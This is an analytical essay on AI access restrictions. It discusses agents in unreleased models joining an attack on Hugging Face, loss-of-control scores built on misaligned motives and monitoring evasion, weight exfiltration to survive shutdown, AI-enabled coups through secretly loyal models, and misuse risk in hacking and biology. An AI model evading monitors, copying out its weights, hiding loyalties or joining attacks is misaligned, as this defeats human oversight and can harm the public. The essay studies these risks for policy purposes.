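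Developers have a good reason to test models without safeguards, because they want to know the most that a model can do. But the least protected copies of a model can then be ones the public never uses, and withholding the model from the public does not remove those copies.

The table is probably a biased sample. Anthropic found its incidents by searching stored test records, eventually about 481 million. Companies would find it harder to spot the same failure in a customer's product, and nobody keeps central records of what downloaded models do. The incidents are strong evidence that withholding a model is not enough to prevent loss of control, but they do little to show that releasing one is harmless.

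Other restrictions would have helped. After the attack, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly, limited their internet access and tightened control over model weights. It also began requiring monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning in all tests and training that involve tool use. The company says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. These measures limit what a model can reach or what the developer's own staff can do with it unobserved.

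Laws that apply only when a company releases a product would not cover models that remain unreleased. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter about METR's first risk report, makes this complaint about US lawmakers. METR designed its assessment to examine whole companies at regular intervals, whether or not they were about to release anything.

### What the loss-of-control scores measure

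Waiting for a real loss of control is a bad way to find out which models are dangerous. Huang and colleagues, most of whom work in Beijing, tried to estimate the risk in advance for 13 models. They measured three things: whether a model pursues aims that people did not intend, whether it is capable enough to do serious harm, and whether it can continue despite monitoring. They combined the results of 29 evaluation tasks into one number for each and multiplied the three numbers:

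**loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harmful capability × monitoring evasion**

They multiplied the three measures because they think loss of control requires all three. A capable model with no bad motives, for instance, would score zero. Multiplication also makes the scores look low, since a model with 0.5 on each measure would score only 0.125.

The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These scores are mainly useful for comparing models and are not probabilities that people would lose control of a model.

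To check the score, the team ran each model through 400 simulated cases. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful objective and a separate monitoring model did not catch it. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was only 0.57 for individual scenarios, so the score is better for ranking models than for predicting what one will do in a particular situation.

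The simulations also differ from how control might really be lost. In one published example, an agent had instructions to keep a hidden copy of malware it was supposed to delete. An agent that does this is partly following orders, so the case is closer to misuse than to an AI system developing its own aims.

Still, the results suggest that capability alone does not determine the risk. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often. Most models were good at recognizing their situation, averaging 0.71, but they averaged only 0.21 for sabotage. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are both closed models, so keeping the weights private does not determine how a model behaves.

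The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model from those companies in the 2026 incidents is more recent, so GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 may not fall in the same range.

### More copies and more settings

The clearest argument for withholding a model involves rare faults, which testers can easily miss but wide use would trigger often. In its first review, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006 hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk, a tester who tried 5,000 runs would have about an 81% chance of seeing no harmful ones, while a service that handled ten million a day would produce about 425.

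Ordinary customers rarely ask for a hacking attack, and safeguards would block many of those who do, so the real number should be much lower. But the same arithmetic applies to any rare fault, so a developer can miss one in testing that then occurs regularly after the model is released.

Customers also use models in ways the developer never tried. One might connect a model to a payroll system, another might connect one to a laboratory robot, and a third might let hundreds of agents work together for a week. A model that behaves well in all the developer's tests could misbehave in one of these settings.

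If this happens on a hosted service, the developer can still switch the model off, which it cannot do with downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Open weights could also make a rogue deployment harder to shut down. An agent based on a closed model would have to copy the weights out of the company to survive a shutdown there, while an agent based on an open-weight model could find them online. This matters for loss of control only if the open model is capable enough to evade people for long. OpenAI expects that open models will soon match the abilities of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack.

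Wide release also lets more people misuse a model deliberately, which is a separate reason for restricting it.

### Learning from use

The same arithmetic can support release. A fault that appears once in 23,500 runs will show up sooner in a widely used service than in a small test programme, and it is better to find it in a model that can do only limited damage. This is the idea behind iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successively stronger models so that developers and society learn from each.

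OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases the strategy on how the company expects AI to progress. OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. In that case, experience with weak models would teach people little, and it would make sense to treat each one with great caution as practice for the jump. OpenAI now expects a series of smaller steps, in which each model helps people prepare for the next.

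OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. This is a good argument for watching a model do real work before relying on it, but a much weaker argument for public release, because OpenAI found the failures without releasing the model to the public.

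Another advantage of public release is that more people can look for problems without asking the developer's permission. After the attack on his company, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Huang and colleagues provide a small example of work that outsiders could not do on a model that only its developer can use. They retrained Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to correct the weaknesses that their tests had found, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Telling the monitor which weaknesses to look for reduced the rate further, to 22%.

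Secret models do get some outside scrutiny, but on the developer's terms. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI defined the period they could study, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, and it could redact non-public information. Any of the four companies in METR's first risk report could have silently withdrawn before approving the release of its information. METR admits it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

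METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since a faster race could leave less time for safety work, but the redactions leave other scientists unable to check the conclusions.

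In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI, argues that outside experts need much more of the underlying evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Other scientists cannot help develop such a measure if developers and a few evaluators keep the evidence to themselves. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can compel AI companies to provide documents and testimony after serious incidents.

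Neither proposal requires a company to release its model. Releasing it as a hosted service would also leave important questions unanswered, because customers cannot inspect the model's training. METR's investigators had access to the agents' raw reasoning, which helped them work out why the agents had joined the attack. Large numbers of customers might discover a strange behaviour sooner, but they would struggle to explain it. For understanding how a model could escape control, detailed access for independent researchers is a good substitute for much of what public release offers, as long as the developer cannot choose what they report.

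### Why GPT-2 is a poor guide

OpenAI traces iterative deployment to its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, when it initially held the model back because it feared malicious uses. In April 2026, Altman called that fear "a misplaced worry" but said it led the company to one of its most important discoveries.

OpenAI was worried that people would misuse GPT-2, so the case offers little evidence about loss of control. The model could only continue a piece of text. It could not run programs or send messages to other agents, and it had no company's passwords. Publishing it immediately would therefore have carried no risk that it would break into another company's servers.

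One false alarm about a weak model does not mean that later alarms will be false. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 proved unfounded, but delaying the full release by nine months did little harm. Releasing a much stronger model too early could do far more harm, especially if anyone can download the weights.

Iterative deployment also depends on surviving each mistake and having time to learn from it. It works well for minor failures, which developers can study and correct before the next release, but less well for loss of control, which, as Huang and colleagues point out, people can fully observe only after it has happened. Smaller incidents may give warning, but only if someone recognizes them in time, and OpenAI missed the significance of what its own team saw in May.

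OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones and says it may have to limit some models to trusted users. It might even keep an AI system to itself and release only the tools or technologies the system develops. That would protect the public from some dangers, but OpenAI would still be running the system internally, as it was running the unreleased research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

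## How could AI concentrate power?

When a company keeps its best AI system for internal use, its leaders have a tool that nobody else has. How much power they gain from it depends partly on how many people they still need to help them. Until now, anyone who wanted to rule a country has needed the help of a great many people.

### Why rulers need people who can refuse

A dictator needs police officers, censors, intelligence analysts and bureaucrats, any of whom may steal, lie, leak secrets or plot against him. The capable ones are the most dangerous, since a general who can win a war is also well placed to lead a coup. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) that dictators have therefore usually chosen loyal subordinates over talented ones, and that their states govern badly as a result.

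Elected leaders also depend on people who can refuse their orders. In 1973 the two most senior officials at the US Justice Department left their posts rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Soldiers often refuse to join coups, partly because no officer wants to end up on the losing side. Each tries to guess what the others will do, and a plot can collapse because too few people expect it to succeed.

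Workers have influence because they can strike, and because a government that depends on their taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states and economies have reliably served human interests only because they needed human participation. If AI did most of the work, governments could rely on taxes from AI companies, much as some now rely on oil. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, a post from the research group EuroSafeAI, notes that oil states have a poor political record. Ordinary people could lose power in this way without anyone planning it.

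Some governments have already announced that they want to rely on fewer human workers. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates said that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its news anchors aren't real people, and that she likes this because the police won't search their homes. Gunitsky adds that such anchors also won't interrupt a live broadcast with an anti-war sign, as one Russian television employee did after the invasion of Ukraine. The UAE's announcement doesn't show that its plan will work, and replacing newsreaders is far from replacing an army. But if AI could do all these jobs, a ruler could have a capable state without the people who might turn against him.

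### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examined how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organization Forethought. They considered AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. No such system existed when they wrote, but they thought one could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

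They also expect such AI to be available in enormous numbers. By one estimate they use, the largest AI company in 2030 could have computing power equal to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough for roughly 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run this many copies at human speed:

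**10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million, up to 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion**

Each copy could work 8,760 hours a year, almost five times as long as an average American worker, so together they would do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. About 20 million people work full time in research and development worldwide. The company would therefore control the equivalent of a quarter of that workforce at the low end and 2,500 times that workforce at the high end. Davidson and colleagues find the high end more plausible. The range is wide mostly because so little is known about the brain, but even the equivalent of 5 million people would be an extraordinary workforce for one person to command.

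Such a workforce could be openly loyal to a leader. In one of the report's scenarios, a country in a military crisis hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but do not specify which comes first if the two conflict. Some of the robots will carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. The head of state's request for obedient robots sounds reasonable because he is the commander-in-chief, and he need not have been planning a coup when he made it.

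It is also hard to say what the robots should do instead, because in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts may disagree about what is legal, and an AI system may have only the president's account of what has happened. Even without robots, loyal AI could help a ruler, for instance by replacing the officials who run elections. After a coup, a ruler could use it to break a strike, or even to replace the people who helped him take power.

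AI could also appear to serve an army or a ministry while being secretly loyal to someone else. Davidson and colleagues consider the head of a leading AI company the most likely person to arrange this. In 2025, building in a secret loyalty would have taken a lot of technical work and been hard to hide from coworkers. Once AI systems do AI research, a chief executive could order them to do this work too, and no other human would need to know. Each generation of AI could then pass the loyalty on to the next, eventually including the systems that run the army's drones.

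Auditors might catch this, but only with enough access. In an experiment that the report cites, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. The teams that could examine the model's training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI capabilities that would help them seize power, even if no army or ministry used AI. They could design weapons without employing anyone who might expose them, or hack into weapons that the army already had. They might not need to defeat the whole army, because some past coups succeeded with a few battalions that stopped other forces from intervening. They could also use AI to plan a more conventional rise to power, for example by finding gaps in a constitution or writing propaganda.

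Davidson and colleagues think access to the most advanced AI could narrow in two ways. First, there may be fewer leading developers, because the cost of developing the most advanced models has been rising about 2.5-fold a year and a government might merge the developers into one project. Second, fewer people within each developer may be able to use the strongest systems. Researchers need these systems for their work today, but AI could replace the researchers. The company might also bar most employees from using dangerous abilities for safety reasons, while the chief executive demanded an exception, citing productivity, or a head of state did so, citing national security. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of internal deployment, describes a similar scenario, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next AI system and gradually start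 using it for their own ends.

Even if everyone had the same model, people with more computing power could get better results from it. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 solved about 20% of the problems on a mathematics test when it used little computing power and about 80% when it used much more. An executive who decides how an AI company uses its chips could therefore get much better work out of a model than a customer could.

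### How the dangers reinforce each other

An executive whose AI workforce obeys only him can order it to build secret loyalties into the next generation of AI systems. If he also has exclusive access to the strongest AI, auditors will lack tools good enough to detect those loyalties. Once many people rely on secretly loyal AI, it can work better for him than for everyone else, which widens his advantage.

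The report illustrates this with a fictional US government project in 2030 that brings all advanced AI development under one director, Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Later he fears that the Pentagon will misuse his work. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and his AI workforce builds them that way. The military tests the new systems, but nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect the hidden loyalty. When the president moves toward war, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

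Reeves starts with broad authority and a sincere fear of what others would do with his technology, not with a plan to take power. At each step he can tell himself he is preventing something worse. The story is invented, and it depends on tests failing at every stage and on an army that can no longer fight without his machines. It is mainly useful for showing when someone could have stopped him, which is mostly early on, while other people still work on the project.

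### Forethought's remedies

Davidson and colleagues propose rules for developers and governments, and match each rule to the route to power that it should block.

| Proposed rule | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| AI systems follow the law and refuse to help people break it | Most routes to a coup |
| No one person commands enough military AI to stage a coup | A leader who sends in robots on his own authority |
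| AI systems refuse to help anyone evade a developer's security or add secret loyalties | Secret loyalties |
| Armed forces use AI from several independent developers | One developer's secret loyalties spreading through the armed forces |
| Defenders use powerful hacking AI to secure critical systems before its wide release | Hackers taking over military AI |
| Governments closely oversee weapons development that uses AI | A secret arsenal |
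| Many people have access to AI for strategy and general intellectual work | One group outwitting everyone else |
| Government AI does not serve a party's interests | A gradual slide out of democracy |

Developers would write some of these rules into the documents that describe how a model should behave, and into their contracts with governments. To enforce the rules, the report recommends that outside groups try to make models break them, and that auditors examine training data and, ideally, code. Developers should record how their own staff use AI, and different human teams should control different stages of development. Developers should also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code computed from its weights. Any change to the weights would change the code, so people could detect later tampering.

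The report argues that security must also hold against a company's most senior executives. Most security is meant to stop outsiders and junior staff from stealing things. A system that only the chief executive can override does this, but it doesn't constrain the chief executive.

Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could abolish all these rules on the way to taking over, but point out that a government cannot rewrite its contract with an AI company on its own, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. They also suspect that many potential coup leaders would act only if they had an easy chance.

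I find two of the rules weaker than they look.

Law-abiding AI would offer little protection against a leader who first changes the law, and the report notes that some preparations for a coup may be legal. Buying from several developers does not help if they all depend on the same thing. For example, an army might buy drones from three firms and later discover that all three used one company's model to write the software. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilians could lose control of AI-dependent armed forces, argues more generally that dividing power helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering it.

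### How likely is it?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, a writer who posts as nonplus put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment.

The writer assigned a probability to each of the main routes to such an outcome. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader takes power total only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the growing threat and could use its powers to block it. That figure may understate how much AI companies matter, since one of the two largest routes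 also requires a company's help.

All these numbers rest heavily on the author's guesses. Some are direct gut estimates, and others come from a simple model whose inputs are gut estimates about narrower questions. Breaking a question into parts can reveal a step that a quick guess would miss, but it adds no new evidence, and small differences in the inputs multiply. If a route to power requires three things to happen, raising the chance of each from 50% to 60% raises the chance of the whole route from 12.5% to 21.6%. Few people can tell 50% from 60% by instinct for something that has never happened.

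The author also says that the ranges are wide. The 23% figure is therefore a rough estimate, and readers can't conclude much from the difference between 23% and, say, 15%. The claim that governments are a bigger danger than companies is more useful because readers can examine the reason given for it.

The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment. Suppose a reader thinks the first has an 80% chance of happening and that, if it does, the second has a 75% chance. The chance that both assumptions hold is then 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%, which lowers the risk from this source to 0.60 × 0.23, or about 14%. The estimate does not cover the other 40% of cases, in which a few people might still gain unchecked power with weaker AI, or a misaligned superintelligence might take power for itself.

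### Why solving alignment makes this danger larger

If a scientific breakthrough convinced the same reader that people will certainly solve alignment, the chance that both assumptions hold would rise from 60% to 80%, and the risk of a tiny group controlling the future would rise from about 14% to about 18%. The risk rises because aligned AI is more useful to everyone, including someone who wants to seize power and needs machines he can trust.

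The breakthrough would still be good news, because the reader's estimate of the chance of a misaligned superintelligence would fall from 20% to zero. But some of that danger would be replaced by danger from the people who control the AI.

In a post introducing their report, Davidson and colleagues consider AI-enabled coups about as important as AI takeover and much more neglected. In both scenarios, people build superhuman AI and it seizes power. In a takeover, the AI turns out to be misaligned and seizes power for itself, while in a coup it seizes power for a small group that controls it.

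A coup could also happen if alignment failed. The plotters might take over the country with the help of AI that only pretended to be loyal, and then lose power to it. Solving alignment would remove that risk, but it wouldn't determine whose intentions the AI follows. An AI that reliably obeys the law and one that reliably obeys a general could both count as aligned, but only the first would refuse to help the general overthrow the government.

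### Could a company overpower a state?

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra takes the danger from companies seriously. She starts by arguing that people will need AI to defend against AI. If AI can find software flaws faster than people can, developers need AI to repair them, and if it can commit fraud too quickly for human auditors to follow, auditors need AI as well. Eventually every country's military would depend on AI to protect it from everyone else's.

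This might be tolerable as long as several companies sold AI of similar quality. In June 2026, Cotra wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But she expects that a lead of a few months could matter much more once AI does most AI research, because each improvement would speed up the next.

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), if two companies follow the same path and their capabilities grow at a constant rate, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio, but if growth keeps accelerating, the ratio increases. For example, suppose one company is three months ahead of another, and capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on. After 12 months the leader is about 20% more capable. After 21 months its capability has doubled three times and its rival's only twice, so it is twice as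 capable. About ten weeks later it is almost five times as capable, although its rival is still only three months behind.

Real progress may not follow this pattern, because experiments take time and chips are scarce. In the Forethought report, Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

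Cotra sees two ways a company with such a lead could threaten a government. It could sell its AI to the police and the armed forces, which would then rely on a system that might secretly put the chief executive's orders first. Or it could keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that might threaten even the US military.

One remedy would be to keep several companies equally strong. Cotra points out that this conflicts with preventing AI takeover, because companies in a close race have less time for safety work. She adds that governments would struggle to balance the companies so precisely. She is more interested in two rules. Companies would have to let anyone buy any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. An independent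 party would have to check that companies followed both rules.

The rule on internal models would directly limit exclusive access, but it has a serious drawback. If a company built a model that was excellent at hacking, it would have to sell that model to strangers or stop using it. Perhaps the public version could have more safeguards, but then the company's own version would still be stronger. The rule also would not give buyers as many chips as the company has, so a company running a hundred million copies of a model would still be far more powerful than a customer running a hundred.

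### What stands in the way

Close competition between developers currently limits how much power any one of them can gain. According to data in the Forethought report, four groups trained models among the most expensive of their time between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has also been falling by about a factor of three each year, so groups with less money can often match the best models' abilities a year or two later. Open-weight models may spread those abilities further. Lasting dominance is therefore unlikely as long as a lead of a year or two makes little difference, but such a lead could matter more if Cotra is right about accelerating research.

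Governments can also use force against a company that plots to take power. The police can reach its offices, datacenters and executives, and a government that noticed the plot could seize all of them. But it might not notice, since nothing required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do when the Forethought report appeared. Government force also gives no protection if the government is itself the threat. Linch, a reader replying to Cotra, thought partial or full nationalization much more likely than a company overpowering the state, with the president's officials deciding what AI systems should value and which models companies could release. This fits the November estimates, in which heads of government account for most of the risk.

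AI companies also depend on suppliers and customers. EuroSafeAI's post points out that running AI at scale requires chips from a few firms, such as the designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. A supplier could refuse to sell to a company that was becoming dangerous. This would slow the company's growth, but the company could keep using the chips it already had. Customers could leave, but investors might keep a company going for years if they expected enormous profits later. A company with a large temporary lead might also try to become less dependent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that it could buy up scarce minerals or sites for power stations before others understood their value.

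Gunitsky, who has written on this subject with the security expert Bruce Schneier, doubts that AI could free even a dictator from depending on other people. AI systems need engineers to maintain and retrain them, and a ruler can't judge the engineers' work. The engineers could delay a warning of a coup by a few hours or change which threats the ruler sees. Russia's government seems to understand how much it needs such people. When technology workers began to leave in 2022, it gave them subsidized mortgages and deferments from conscription.

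Most autocracies cannot build frontier models, so they must rent them from abroad. American companies will operate the Emirates' largest AI datacenter, and the US government showed in June 2026 that it could cut foreigners off from American models. Relying on foreign models makes it harder for a small state's ruler to become independent of everyone else, but it also gives the United States more power over him.

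Officials have successfully resisted AI before. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement or nepotism. Local governments found the system intolerable and began to roll it back in 2019. Jie (Jason) Lian writes in the October 2026 issue of the Journal of Democracy that a regime can use AI to identify its opponents but still needs people to act against them, and those people can disobey.

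These objections are strong if AI assists officials, soldiers and engineers, but much weaker if it can replace all of them, as the Forethought report assumes. Gunitsky expects AI to need human engineers for the foreseeable future, but says a prominent AI researcher told him it would soon run itself. If the researcher is right, the engineers will lose their leverage as the soldiers did.

### Which restrictions create exclusive access?

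An access restriction adds to this danger when it leaves only a few people with an ability that helps in seizing power. Blocking weapons advice for everyone adds little to it. If nobody can use a model to design a pathogen, nobody gains an advantage over anyone else, and a pathogen would be a poor tool for someone who wanted to rule a country. People can still use the model to plan a campaign, examine a budget or prepare a lawsuit against the government.

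The block also has to apply inside the company. Developers give some employees versions with few safeguards, so a filter on the public product may leave the company's own staff with access to the help it blocks for everyone else.

Identity checks do little to make access to AI exclusive if nearly anyone can pass them, but they do more if a company or an official can reject people without giving a reason, because those rejected might include journalists or the political opposition.

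Reserving a model for vetted partners is riskier, especially if the model is good at hacking, because a successful cyberattack can disable an opponent's weapons and give the attacker control of them. Davidson and colleagues still want defenders to use such abilities before the public does, with several people closely monitoring that use. But if the partners include the president's security agencies and nobody who works for the legislature or the courts, the people responsible for checking the president will have weaker tools than he does.

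Access to a model is most exclusive when a company uses it internally without releasing it, particularly if the model is good at strategy or AI research. A four-month delay before release gives the company a modest advantage when progress is slow, but could give it an overwhelming one when AI does the research. Davidson and colleagues would ideally give the public access to AI with strategic and general intellectual abilities. If that is too dangerous, they want many people to have access, including staff throughout the company, outside auditors, and the executive and legislative branches of government.

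Some restrictions reduce the danger because they apply to the people in charge. A company could record everything its chief executive asks an AI system to do, or require several people to approve any use of a model without safeguards. Davidson and colleagues imagine a leader who has never thought of a coup until a model without safeguards identifies seizing power as the best way to achieve his goals. If he can only use a model that refuses to help with this, he may never attempt it.

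## What is the case for restricting access?

Restricting access to a model can leave a few people with abilities that nobody else has, so it needs a good justification. The usual one is preventing misuse. A model that could help someone start an epidemic becomes more dangerous as more people can use it unsupervised, because only one of them has to succeed.

The argument has four premises:

1. Some AI capabilities would let people cause mass harm that they could not cause otherwise.
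2. Some people who had these capabilities would use them for that.
3. Attackers can move faster than defenders.
4. Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are public.

All four claims are empirical. Release is almost certainly irreversible, but the other three claims are disputed, and the evidence for them differs between hacking and biology. Even if all four are true, they show only that wide access carries a risk. Whether to restrict a model also depends on how much people value what they would lose, and evidence alone can't settle that.

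### How good is the evidence?

Models are good at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Amodei thinks the cyber risk is already here and that biological risks may soon follow.

The biological evidence is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices completed about 5% of computer-based biology tasks correctly with the internet alone and over 17% with AI.

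Laboratory work is harder. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomized trial of whether AI helps novices in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants worked for up to eight weeks with either AI or only the internet. Those with AI got further through some procedures, but they were not significantly more likely to complete the main series of tasks. So few people in either group completed it that the trial could have missed a real effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

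One explanation is that novices lack skills learned only by practice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on this, because they think the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found another explanation. The models had given bad advice at important points, and 2026 models no longer make those mistakes. The trial is therefore weak evidence that current models are safe. Finding out how much they help would take a new trial.

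Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance and biology. The physician Céline Gounder (2026) counts five biology cases in *Anthropic report*. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the scientists involved had evaded Anthropic's regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic banned accounts but remained uncertain about the scientists' aims. These cases show that some people hide what they are doing, but not that any of them planned an attack.

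The evidence about less deadly crimes is clearer. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. So some people will remove a model's safeguards to do serious harm. Far fewer people want to kill thousands, but the argument for restricting access doesn't depend on there being many.

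The balance between attack and defence depends on the field. A model that finds software flaws can help the owner repair them before anyone exploits them. But the owner then has to install the repair on every affected computer, while an attacker needs only one that is still vulnerable. Bengio and colleagues add that defenders of critical systems need reliable tools and have no standard way to check whether AI tools are reliable. Attackers can try again if a tool fails. Biology may favour attackers more, since a disease can spread much faster than people can develop and manufacture a vaccine.

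Releasing a model's weights differs from hosting it because the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over three million times a month.

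### A simple model of the risk

Suppose *n* people can use a model, and each independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. The chance that one particular person does not is 1 − *p*, so the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. This gives:

**chance of at least one catastrophe in a year = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If *p* is one in a million, the chance is about 1% with 10,000 users and about 63% with a million. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the true value of *p*. The table shows how much the chance depends on it.

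| Users | p = 1 in 1 million | p = 1 in 10 million | p = 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% |

The model explains why a developer might trust nearly all its users and still restrict access. But it is too simple in several ways, most of which can greatly change the answer.

Some users are more dangerous than others, so how much a restriction reduces risk depends more on whom it excludes than on how many. Suppose that 100 of the million users each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rest have none. The average chance is still one in a million, and the total risk is still about 63%. Excluding 900,000 users at random would probably leave about ten of the dangerous ones and reduce the risk to about 10%. A check that caught 90 of the 100 would reduce it just as much, even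 if almost everyone else kept their access.

Users also influence one another. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a skilled team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result for people without those skills to download. Suppose a catastrophe is impossible in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth year such a version raises *p* to ten in a million. The average over the decade is still one in a million. With a million users, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a randomly chosen year is about 10%, not 63%, but about ten catastrophes would be expected in the bad year.

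Wide access can also lower *p* by helping defenders. Going from 10,000 users to a million multiplies the number of possible attackers by 100, so better defences would have to make each attacker 100 times less likely to succeed to keep the risk at 1%. That is a large reduction, but it is conceivable for software, where one repair can protect millions of computers. Better defences also work against attackers who use other tools, a benefit the formula doesn't include.

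### Only the added risk counts

The formula gives the total risk from everyone who has the model, including people who could have done the same harm without it. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. If each of a million people already has a 0.9-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and a new model raises this to one in a million, the total risk rises from about 59% to 63%, so the release adds only about four percentage points.

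OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows why the choice of comparison matters. When OpenAI tested the model before releasing it in August 2025, it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on practical knowledge related to biological risk. But according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored about the same as open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which anyone could already download. Those models are the better baseline because OpenAI can block dangerous requests to its closed model.

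Withholding a general model achieves less if attackers can already get help elsewhere, and specialized biology software can matter as much here as other chatbots. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 AI tools for biology in which only 3% had any safeguards. However, an unskilled person may need the general model to operate such tools.

Both Bengio and colleagues and Tse and colleagues warn that small additions can still build up. Suppose ten developers in turn release slightly better models, and each release raises *p* by 0.1 in a million. With a million users, the first release adds about ten percentage points to the risk and the tenth about four. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds fairly little, but together they have raised the risk from zero to 63%. A developer that compares its model only with the previous release will miss this, so it also needs to ask how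 the whole series has changed the risk.

The case for restricting a model is also weaker if competitors will soon match it, because its marginal risk falls once they do. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4 with DeepSeek's open R1. Anthropic had flagged Opus 4 for potentially high risk from biological and other weapons, but in July 2025 an updated R1 was ahead on overall capability. That doesn't prove R1 was equally dangerous, since general benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge. But if it was, Anthropic's precautions offered little protection, because attackers could use R1 instead.

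### What a hosted service can still do

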